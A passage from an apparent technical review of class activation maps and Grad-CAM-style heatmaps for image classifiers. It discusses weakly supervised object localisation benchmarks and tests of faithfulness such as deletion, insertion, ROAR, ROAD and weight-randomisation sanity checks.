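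Another fault is that feature maps with negative weights are often active inside the object. A feather pattern that is common in other species may count against the bird's own species, which leaves a hole in the map where the bird is. The remaining fault is that the threshold is set relative to the map's maximum, so the box depends on a single cell. In the example, the head's value of 32 raises the threshold above every body cell. Bae and colleagues proposed a solution to this, which *Bridging the Gap Between Classification and Localization* (Kim, 2022) describes as a normalisation that limits the map's maximum value. They reported the best results at the time on CUB, ImageNet and OpenImages.

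### What image labels leave open

Even a perfect classifier may not provide enough information to separate an object from its background. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, prove this for a simplified case in which every patch of a picture shows one recognisable thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. They assume that the model knows the exact probability that a picture is labelled "duck" given any one patch, and that it uses this probability as the patch's score. A threshold can separate duck from background only if

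$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{object patch})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{background patch})} \ge 1$$

for every pair of an object patch and a background patch. If water is better evidence for a duck than feet are, any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water.

A patch of background can be stronger evidence for a class than a patch of the object itself. Suppose we sample equal numbers of patches from duck pictures and other pictures. Webbed feet make up 2% of the duck patches and 1% of the others, because geese and gulls have them too, and water makes up 50% of the duck patches and 10% of the others. The probability of "duck" is then 2/3 for a patch of feet and 5/6 for a patch of water. Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with duck photographs that contain far more water than feet, but the rarity of feet alone doesn't cause it. If webbed feet appeared only in duck pictures,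 a patch of feet would identify a duck with certainty, however rare such patches were.

The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to add pictures of water without ducks. If enough were added to raise the share of water in the other patches to 50%, the probability for water would fall to 1/2, and a threshold between 1/2 and 2/3 would keep the feet and exclude the water. Choe and colleagues recommend collecting such pictures, along with more duck pictures in which the feet are visible. Pictures of empty track would help in the same way with trains.

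### Location labels used for tuning

If image labels alone can't solve the task, the published improvements must have relied on other information. Choe and colleagues argue that much of it came from location labels used to choose settings. Hide-and-Seek chose its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", SPG searched a grid of possible values, and several papers compared settings directly on the test set.

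The threshold matters because erasing makes the maps flatter. A map that falls off slowly from its peak produces a larger box at a threshold of 20%, even if it doesn't separate the bird from the background any better. Class activation maps might produce an equally large box at a lower threshold. According to Choe and colleagues, the original method uses a threshold of 20% of the maximum, CutMix uses 15%, and the thresholds in the code for ACoL and SPG are unknown. Implementations also differed in how they normalised the maps.

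The usual measure also mixes localisation with classification. Choe and colleagues measured classification separately and found that Hide-and-Seek and ACoL were on average 2.8 and 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the network used for plain class activation maps. Part of their apparent gain in localisation may therefore have come from better classification.

### A test on equal terms

Choe and colleagues retested the methods with three kinds of networks on ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. They divided each dataset into training pictures with only class labels, a small set with location labels for choosing settings, and a test set. The small set had 10 pictures per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on each network and dataset, which took about 9,000 GPU hours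 in total. They evaluated each method's map for the correct class, so recognition errors did not count, and compared each method at its best threshold.

A later journal version uses a stricter test. It averages box accuracy over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, uses outlines instead of boxes for the birds, and evaluates each network at the end of training instead of at the point when it performed best. The numbers are averages over all datasets and networks, and those with a plus or minus sign show the difference from class activation maps in percentage points.

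| Method | Conference version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Few-shot baseline | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| Centre baseline | 52.3 | 50.5 |

None of the five newer methods was a real improvement on CAM. Individual results rose or fell by several points depending on the network and dataset, with no clear pattern. In the journal version, which divided by the maximum instead of using min-max normalisation, CutMix scored 0.2 points higher than CAM and the other four scored lower. The newer methods were also harder to train. On CUB, 43% of ACoL training runs and 37% of SPG runs failed.

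The centre baseline ignores the picture and predicts a region in the middle. In the conference version, it found 59.7% of the birds in CUB at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 41.0% for Zhou and colleagues at the same threshold. The comparison is a little unfair because the baseline's box had the best size for the test set, but it shows that a method can score far above the chance level of 5.5% without using the picture. This is possible because people tend to photograph birds in the middle of the frame. The trained methods did worse than this baseline in two thirds of the trials with random settings on CUB. Choe and colleagues suspect that the dataset is poorly suited to the task because every picture contains a bird, so the network never has to learn what distinguishes a bird from its surroundings.

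The few-shot baseline is the more important comparison. It trains a network directly on the small set with location labels, instead of using that set only to choose settings. In the journal version by Choe and colleagues, this network scored 85.0% on the CUB bird dataset, compared with 70.8% for class activation maps, and 65.6% compared with 62.4% on ImageNet. It overtook the maps with one labelled picture per class on CUB and OpenImages, and with three on ImageNet. For CUB, one picture per class already means 200 pictures, and the network only has to separate the foreground from the background, not recognise the species. Choe and colleagues conclude that anyone with a few location labels should probably train on them, and that plain class activation maps are the best choice without any.

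They also tested several gradient methods for locating objects. On OpenImages, class activation maps scored 60.5%, compared with 57.5% for Integrated Gradients, the best gradient method, and 54.8% for simple input gradients. This ranking applies only to localisation, because a heatmap's overlap with an object doesn't show whether the classifier used the whole object.

### Choosing settings without location labels

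Choe and colleagues chose settings using location labels, but people who use weakly supervised localisation usually do so because they have no such labels. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) object to choosing settings this way, and to using the test set's bounding boxes to choose the best threshold.

In one set of experiments, class activation maps from a ResNet-50 located 70.4% of the birds when ground-truth bounding boxes guided the choice of model, but only 29.4% when classification accuracy alone did. Localisation is often best early in training and then declines while classification keeps improving, so the best classifier is a poor choice for finding objects.

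Murtaza and colleagues replace the missing boxes with automatic ones. They tested three sources of these pseudo-boxes:

- Selective Search, an older program that merges similar neighbouring regions and needs no training.
- A region proposal network, which learned to find objects of any kind from boxes in other datasets.
- CLIP, which produces a heatmap for the class name. An automatic threshold turns the heatmap into boxes, and the largest one counts.

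The first two produce many candidate boxes per picture. Murtaza and colleagues keep the boxes that contain the highest point of a trained classifier's class activation map. If several remain, they take the one for which the classifier is most confident. They then use the pseudo-boxes to choose both the model and one threshold for all test pictures.

Class activation maps located 68.0% of the birds when the threshold was chosen with CLIP's boxes and 68.9% with those of the region proposal network, almost as many as with real boxes. Selective Search's boxes had an average IoU of only 40% with the real ones, and the threshold chosen with them reduced the result to 22.8%. The protocol needs no location labels for the new dataset, but the region proposal network learned from boxes elsewhere. CLIP's boxes come from a heatmap too, so an error that both heatmaps share, such as including the branch,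 would go unnoticed.

Murtaza and colleagues also retested newer methods. These are the shares of objects located at an IoU of 0.5 when CLIP's boxes guided all choices:

| Method | Network | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 63.9% |
| Hide-and-Seek | ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 63.1% |
| ACoL | ResNet-50 | 72.2% | 62.8% |
| ADL | ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 65.0% |
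| SCM (2022) | DeiT-S, a transformer | 92.2% | 61.4% |
| SAT (2023) | DeiT-S, a transformer | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The erasing methods do better on birds here than in the tests by Choe and colleagues, possibly because Murtaza and colleagues tried many more combinations of settings. On ImageNet, the differences remain about one percentage point in either direction. The two transformer methods are far ahead on birds, but only SAT also improves on ImageNet. Both use a different network, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the methods themselves.

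On birds, both roughly match the few-shot baseline's average of 92.0% in the first study by Choe and colleagues. On ImageNet, SAT exceeds the baseline's average of 66.3%. That baseline used older networks, so a few-shot transformer might do better, but the advantage of few-shot training over methods without location labels is less clear than it was in 2020.

Measuring success at a single IoU threshold can also hide differences. In the tests with real boxes, Hide-and-Seek located slightly fewer ImageNet objects than class activation maps did (63.8% against 64.1%), but its boxes had a higher average IoU (58.5% against 57.9%). Murtaza and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average IoU.

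### Heatmaps as seeds for segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and drawing the outlines needed for training takes much more work than naming the objects in an image. Class activation maps can reduce this work. A classifier trained on image labels first produces a map for each class in an image. The pixels with the highest values very likely belong to the class and become seeds. A second step extends the seeds to neighbouring pixels that look similar, and an ordinary segmentation network then trains on the result in place of hand-drawn outlines. Most methods for weakly supervised segmentation begin with class activation maps or Grad-CAM, according to *Anti-Adversarially Manipulated Attributions for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation and Object Localization*.

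Seeds, like boxes, tend to cover only an object's distinctive parts, and their errors carry over into the training data. Eshghi and colleagues describe several remedies. SEAM trains the classifier so that its map changes in the same way as the picture when, for example, the picture is resized, and then refines each pixel using similar neighbours. AdvCAM, from "Anti-Adversarially Manipulated Attributions", alters the picture so that regions the classifier had ignored begin to contribute to the map. RPIM first groups pixels into small uniform regions, then evens out the values within each region and between related ones. For transformers, CTI adds a background token to reduce false positives, which addresses the gap that Zhu and colleagues had pointed out.

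Comparing similar classes can also improve localisation. Finer-CAM explains the difference between two class scores, and it located birds and cars better than Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM, which each explained a single class score. It works best when the two classes look similar.

### CLIP, DINO and SAM

By 2026, many methods no longer relied on the classifier alone. Eshghi and colleagues describe a shift towards large pretrained models, which add information about objects that image labels lack. CLIP can produce a map for any named class. DINO, a family of transformers that includes DINOv2, produces features that indicate which patches belong together. SAM, Meta's Segment Anything Model, outlines objects of any kind, and some methods use its outlines to train better class activation maps.

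Murtaza and colleagues found that boxes from CLIP's heatmaps had an average IoU of 68.8% with the real boxes on birds and 64.4% on ImageNet, although CLIP had not been trained on either dataset for this purpose. Class activation maps from a ResNet-50 reached 56.7% and 57.9%, even though the model and threshold were chosen using real boxes. The images were not the same, so the comparison is approximate.

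The newer methods solve different tasks, so no single figure describes their accuracy. Eshghi and colleagues point out that CLIP's box accuracy for a text prompt can't be compared directly with results on birds that also require identifying the right species. Segmentation scores measure the overlap of outlines instead of boxes.

SAM was trained on a huge number of outlines, so a method that uses it no longer depends on image labels alone, even if nobody drew outlines for the new dataset. Eshghi and colleagues also list evidence from mixed sources as a weakness of these methods when used as explanations. If a classifier recognises a train by its front and SAM extends the highlighted area to the last carriage, the map locates the train better but no longer shows which part the classifier used.

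## How faithfulness is measured

A test of faithfulness has to compare a heatmap with what the model used, rather than with the object, as localisation tests do. Nobody can directly see what the model used, so researchers rely on indirect tests, most of which change either the picture or the model and record what happens.

### Why overlap with the object is the wrong test

Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. Scoring a heatmap against the outline of a train assumes that the classifier recognised the train from the train itself. If it used the tracks, a heatmap that correctly highlights them gets a low score, even though the fault is in the model. The heatmap should instead be compared with a drawing of the locations the model used, but people can't make one, and if they could, they wouldn't need heatmaps. Asking people how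 well a map focuses on the named object has the same flaw, since they are estimating the overlap by eye.

Draelos and Carin's own results support the argument. Grad-CAM matched the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM did, although HiResCAM is the method that provably shows which cells those networks used. They chose the best threshold for each method, class and network, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the difference. Which method matched better also varied by class. In the DenseNet, HiResCAM did better on aeroplanes (35.5% against 30.6%) and worse on potted plants (14.8% against 19.2%), although it was exact for both.

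Draelos and Carin consider IoU useful when a map provably shows what the model used, because the overlap then indicates how far the model relies on the object. They take their low IoU figures as a sign that both networks made some use of the background. However, IoU is also low when a model uses only part of the object, such as a bird's head. The share of the map that falls inside the object's outline would separate these two cases better.

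### Deletion, insertion and average drop

Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can show that a method is faithful. Their proof for HiResCAM covers cells but not pixels, and no proof exists for many networks. Researchers therefore test heatmaps by removing pixels and recording how the output changes.

Suppose a photograph consists of four patches: the tracks, the front of a train, its carriages and the sky. The classifier gives "train" a probability of 0.9, to which the tracks contribute 0.6, the front 0.2, the carriages 0.1 and the sky 0. One heatmap ranks the patches in that order, which matches the classifier. Another ranks the front first, then the carriages, the tracks and the sky, which is closer to what most people would expect.

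The deletion test blacks out the patches in the heatmap's order, starting with the most important, and records the probability after each step. The insertion test starts from a black picture and restores the patches in the same order. Each test produces a curve, and its score is the area under the curve. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, define the deletion score as

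$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P_c(x_{-r})\, dr$$

where $x_{-r}$ is the picture without the top-ranked share $r$ of its pixels and $P_c$ is the probability of the class. In the example, the curves are:

| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, tracks first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Deletion, train first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
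| Insertion, tracks first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, train first | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

A faithful map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The map that ranks the tracks first does better on both, while the other would score higher on IoU with the train. Both tests use only the order of the patches, so they can't show whether a map exaggerates the difference between two patches it ranks correctly.

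Average drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to evaluate Grad-CAM++, keeps the highlighted area instead of removing it. The test multiplies the picture by the heatmap, so that only bright areas stay visible, and measures how far the probability falls as a percentage of its original value:

$$\text{Average drop} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\max(P_i - O_i,\; 0)}{P_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability for picture $i$, $O_i$ is the probability after masking, and $M$ is the number of pictures. A lower value is better. If each heatmap in the example shows only its top patch, the drop is 33% for the tracks and 78% for the front of the train. The measure favours large maps. A heatmap that is equally bright everywhere leaves the picture unchanged and has an average drop of zero, although it contains no information about the model.

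### Holes in the picture

The probabilities in the example fall only because evidence disappears. A real network's training images probably include no trains with a black rectangle across them. If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing tracks or the unfamiliar rectangle, and the test doesn't show which. A hole can even add evidence, for instance if a black disc looks like a wheel.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every picture in the training and test sets. It then trains a new network on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures, so the network is tested on the same kind of picture it was trained on. A large fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the picture lacked.

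However, ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the heatmap explained. If ROAR removes the tracks from the train photographs, the new network can learn to recognise trains by their fronts, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The tracks would then look unimportant, although the original classifier depended on them. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If every train photograph has a grey strip where the tracks were, the new network can learn that a grey strip means "train". ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since each heatmap method and each share of removed pixels requires another round of training.

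ROAD, short for "remove and debias", uses the original network without retraining it. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the filled area blends into its surroundings and its outline is harder to recognise. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar holes, but the result still differs from a natural photograph. A large filled area is unusually smooth, and neighbouring pixels can restore some of the evidence the test was meant to remove.

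### Comparing deletion scores between models

How much the filling matters is clear from the study by Jia and colleagues, who tested heatmaps for factory inspection. Their main dataset consists of wafer maps, small grids that show which chips on a silicon disc are defective. They trained four networks from scratch to recognise nine classes, most of them defect patterns such as a ring or a scratch. Three networks used Grad-CAM. The fourth, ViT-Tiny, is a transformer with a class token and used attention rollout. Jia and colleagues ran the deletion test on 198 wafer maps, filling the removed pixels either with zeros, which stand for the background, or with a blurred version of the image:

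| Network and heatmap | Deletion area, zeros | Deletion area, blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

With zeros, the ViT's heatmaps appear about twice as faithful as any other. With blur, the ResNet's are best and the ViT's are third. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small, well-localised defect leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise, which penalises the precise maps from attention rollout. Zeros remove the defect completely, but Jia and colleagues note that zeros in the middle of a wafer can create patterns unlike anything in the training data. They therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the combination of model, heatmap method and filling.

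Even with the same filling, the areas depend on how confident each model is. If a second classifier assigned half of each probability in the train example, its deletion area would be 0.11 instead of 0.21, although the heatmap and the relative importance of the patches would be the same. A low deletion area may therefore come from a model that assigns low probabilities, or from one whose probability drops sharply wherever a hole is made.

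Comparing each map with a random order of pixels for the same model partly solves this problem. On the wafers, random orders had deletion areas of 0.480 for the ViT, 0.498 for the ResNet and 0.508 for the DenseNet. Attention rollout on the ViT was clearly better than the random order, but Grad-CAM was only slightly better on the ResNet and worse on the DenseNet. Grad-CAM on the ViT scored 0.492, which suggests that the ViT's low score with attention rollout came from the heatmap method and not from the network.

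The poor result for Grad-CAM doesn't contradict the derivation of class activation maps. The wafer images measure only 64 × 64 pixels, and a standard ResNet18 reduces them to a 2 × 2 grid, so a map can be exact for the four cells and still be a poor guide to which pixels matter. The ResNet's maps highlighted the upper left corner of nearly every wafer, whatever the defect. Because the grid is so coarse, these results are weak evidence about Grad-CAM on larger images.

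Jia and colleagues also tested RISE, which runs a model on thousands of randomly masked copies of a picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that keep the class's probability high. On the wafers, RISE's deletion areas were between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks. RISE builds its map by blacking out parts of the picture, and the deletion test evaluates the map in much the same way, which may explain some of this advantage. RISE had no such advantage on their second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects, where the ResNet had a deletion area of 0.886 with RISE and 0.413 with Grad-CAM.

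Deletion scores can rank several heatmaps of the same model if the deleted pixels are always filled in the same way, but they don't show that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's.

### Grad-CAM's comparison with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by checking whether its maps were bright where occlusion changed the class score most. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all locations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Averaged over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for class activation maps.

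They conclude from this that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. A rank correlation of 0.254 is low. Its square is about 0.06, so the order in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the order of the other. The comparison with class activation maps is also uneven because they need a modified network, which may account for part of the difference. Occlusion is an imperfect reference because it leaves holes in the picture.

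Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, 0.261. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer map from guided backpropagation, which computes gradients for the pixels but sets negative values to zero at each nonlinear step on the way back. Guided backpropagation alone reached 0.168. Selvaraju and colleagues designed the combination to show details that a coarse Grad-CAM map can't show, such as a cat's stripes.

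The same paper compares Grad-CAM with maps of where people looked when answering questions about pictures. The rank correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 question-picture pairs, which is better than chance. This comparison uses the same calculation as the occlusion test, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

A heatmap can't explain what a network has learned if it looks the same for a network that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea, both of which change the model and keep the input image the same.

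The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones. In Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, they randomised the weights in 17 steps from the output down to the input, computing a new heatmap after each step. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged. They also ran the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

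In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it was over 95% accurate on them. The network could only achieve this by memorising, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. If its heatmaps resemble those of a properly trained network, they can't explain a relationship between pictures and labels. In Adebayo and colleagues' example, an explanation that stays the same when CT scans are given random diagnoses can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

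They compared the heatmaps by eye and with several measures:

- Rank correlation, both with the signs of the values and after removing them.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which describe the directions of edges in each map.

The maps from simple input gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights changed, so Adebayo and colleagues count these methods as passing the test. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when all the weights were random.

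Grad-CAM's map changes because its weights are averaged gradients, which depend on the layers above the feature maps. In the earlier dog example, output weights of 3 and −1 highlighted the top left corner. Replacing them with random weights of −1 and 2 changes the class activation map to −4 and 0 in the top row and 4 in both bottom cells, so the highlight moves to the bottom.

Guided backpropagation behaves more like an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one convolutional layer to show how edges get into gradient maps. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which surrounding positions are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges can appear in the map even when the weights are random. They also cite theoretical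 work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, which dims some areas but keeps the fine detail from guided backpropagation. It can therefore fail the randomisation test even though it had the highest correlation with occlusion.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, and SSIM may rate two smooth maps as similar even if their bright areas differ. The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the maps keep their signs. Its maps stayed similar when the signs were removed, and the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation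 fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights. A method that reversed every sign in a class activation map would depend on the weights just as much, even though it would highlight evidence against a class as evidence for it. Grad-CAM also depends on the weights in the earlier two-cell example, although it puts half of the evidence in the wrong cell. A method that returned new random noise each time would also appear to pass, because its maps would always differ.

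### Objections to the randomisation tests

A method can fail a sanity check without ignoring the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an MNIST picture contains only a digit on a plain background. A random network may therefore respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. The two heatmaps can then be similar because both are correct. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since they usually show one object near the centre.

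Yona and Greenfeld express this in terms of cause and effect. The task determines both the pictures and what the trained model learns, so it can distort the apparent effect of the model on the heatmap. They therefore propose averaging the effect over several tasks $t$ that could include the same picture $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the picture. The original tests include only ordinary tasks, such as recognising the digit.

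One set of experiments used tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of an image than a random one. In one task, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, were placed side by side, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet18 was about 77% accurate on these pairs. In the examples shown, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. Its maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned.

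This weakens the case against guided backpropagation but doesn't show that it explains models reliably. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example heatmaps for specially designed tasks, and they tested only guided backpropagation and ordinary input gradients, not Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM. Someone looking at a guided backpropagation map for an ordinary ImageNet photograph still may not be able to tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they are concerned that, with suitable tasks, the test may be too easy to pass to help people choose between methods.

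In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trace some sanity-check failures to the step in which Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. This factor doesn't depend on the model, so it adds the same outlines to every map. When they left it out, the maps for Inception became random after a few layers were randomised, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was almost half that of the usual version. For a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the maps from both versions changed after randomisation, so results from images don't carry over directly to text.

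Draelos and Carin argue that HiResCAM avoids this problem because it multiplies gradients by feature maps rather than by the original picture. However, feature maps also preserve much of the picture's layout. When randomisation starts at the output, they stay the same until it reaches the layers that produce them. A map with strong values in one area may therefore still dominate the heatmap after the layers above it are randomised. At that stage, even a faithful method can be expected to produce heatmaps with some similarity to the originals.

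### How far the tests agree

Researchers now use many measures of faithfulness and study how they disagree. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) note that different measures often give conflicting results for the same explanations. They express ten measures in one notation. Four remove sets of patches and check whether the total importance of each set matches the change in output. The other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the order of the patches.

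They also prove that if one map had the best possible correlation for every collection of removed sets, it would also have the best order on the other six measures. But such a map need not exist. Suppose that covering one of a train's two headlights doesn't affect the score, covering both lowers it by 1 point, and covering the number plate lowers it by 0.3. Tested alone, the plate matters more than either headlight. But once the left headlight is covered, covering the right one lowers the score by 1 point, while covering the plate lowers it by only 0.3. No single set of importance values for the patches gives the right order in both situations, so the best map depends on which patches the test removes.

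Guo and colleagues then trained a network to produce heatmaps with high scores. It achieved the highest overall faithfulness score on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. Its training examples were heatmaps that had already scored well on the same ten measures, and its training objective directly rewarded high correlation. The result shows that a network can learn to score well on the measures, but it is weaker evidence that the network's heatmaps are more faithful.

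Some measures also change with the scale of a model's output. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, where lower is better, for Integrated Gradients on ten pictures. Randomising the weights in Inception's last layer improved the average from 2.84 to 0.06, but randomising more layers raised it to over 12 million at one point. A random last layer probably produces smaller outputs, and therefore smaller errors. Like deletion areas, these values can't be compared directly between models.

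Jia and colleagues provide a practical example of disagreement from their second dataset, MVTec AD. It contains photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, with outlines of the defects. The networks only had to decide whether an object was defective. Using the same heatmap method for each network as before, they measured deletion, insertion and overlap with the defect on 200 photographs:

| Network | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | IoU with the defect |
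|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |

The ViT's maps overlap most with the defects but have the worst deletion score. Jia and colleagues conclude that overlap and faithfulness are not interchangeable. Deletion and insertion also rank the three networks with Grad-CAM in opposite orders. The ResNet is best by deletion and worst by insertion, and the DenseNet is the reverse.

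A difference in confidence could produce this reversal. A network that keeps predicting "defective" when much of the picture is missing has a large area under both curves, which worsens its deletion score but improves its insertion score. With RISE, the DenseNet's deletion and insertion areas were almost identical, at 0.938 and 0.937, so its prediction hardly depended on which pixels remained. The task may contribute, because a blacked-out patch on a manufactured object can itself look like a defect.

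## Whether a heatmap shows where the model looked

People usually consult a heatmap to find out which part of the picture the model relied on. The review by Eshghi and colleagues cautions that a heatmap is not a complete explanation, but still describes it as a view of "where the model looked". To get from "this region is bright" to "the model relied on this region", a reader has to accept four premises:

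1. The weight of each feature map reflects how the model uses that map at every position.
2. A cell of the feature maps stands for the patch of the image beneath it.
3. The class score is what needs explaining.
4. The location of the evidence is enough of a reason for the answer.

Any one of them can fail while the others hold. For example, a map may show each cell's exact contribution to the score and still mislead because the features in a cell came from pixels elsewhere in the image.

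### One weight for every position

Most methods in this family give each feature map a single weight. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), it is still typical to compute this weight from gradients aggregated over the whole map. A cell that the later layers ignore therefore gets the same weight as the others, as the earlier two-cell example showed.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which this must happen. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. They then permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer, so nothing in those rows can affect a class score. The top five rows still can, and they respond to pixels well below their own position, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels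 (24%) have no effect on the scores.

After training, the masked network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the drop was small because ImageNet objects tend to be in the centre.

They tested the heatmaps on two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal above another. A correct heatmap would be zero throughout the blind strip, so they measured each heatmap's norm there (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as a percentage of the whole map's norm.

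| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the share of the map's summed squares that lies in the blind strip, not a percentage of the highlighted area. A uniform map would score about 49, because the strip covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49. Eigen-CAM therefore highlights the strip about as strongly as a uniform map would. A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the summed squares lie in the strip, a modest amount, although Grad-CAM's scores varied a lot between pictures. The experiment is valuable because the model was built so that the strip could not influence it, so nobody has to guess whether the model used that area. *CAM-Based Methods Can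 See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) repeats these figures.

They also prove a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the bottom half of the image are zero, so the network can't use that half. All the other weights are random, as they are before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero at every position, including those in the unused half, unless the image patch there is completely black. The brighter the patch, the higher the guaranteed minimum for this expected value.

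In such a random network, the value at a given position is as likely to be negative as positive before clipping. Clipping turns the negative values into zeros and keeps the positive ones, so the expected value is positive. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM can highlight places the network ignores, but not that it will do so for a trained network. The evidence that this happens in a trained network comes from the masked VGG network.

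Many common networks don't have this problem. With global average pooling and one linear layer, every cell of a feature map has the same weight in the class score, so class activation mapping and Grad-CAM are correct to use a single weight for each map. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend its restriction to a single linear layer by pointing out that this ending has been dominant since ResNet. A ResNet averages its feature maps before the linear layer, while the network in the theorem flattens them and so has a separate weight for each position.

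Global pooling avoids this problem only at the last layer, because the weights can differ between positions in earlier layers. It also helps only methods whose weights match the output weights. Eigen-CAM doesn't benefit, because it ignores the output weights.

HiResCAM avoids the blind strip in the masked network because it multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which is zero in the nine disconnected rows. But its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, though only 24% of the picture has no effect on the network's answer. Pixels in the other 37% can change the answer through cells higher up. The heatmap is misleading even though the weights are right for every disconnected cell, because the cells don't line up with the pixels that affect them.

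### What lies beneath a cell

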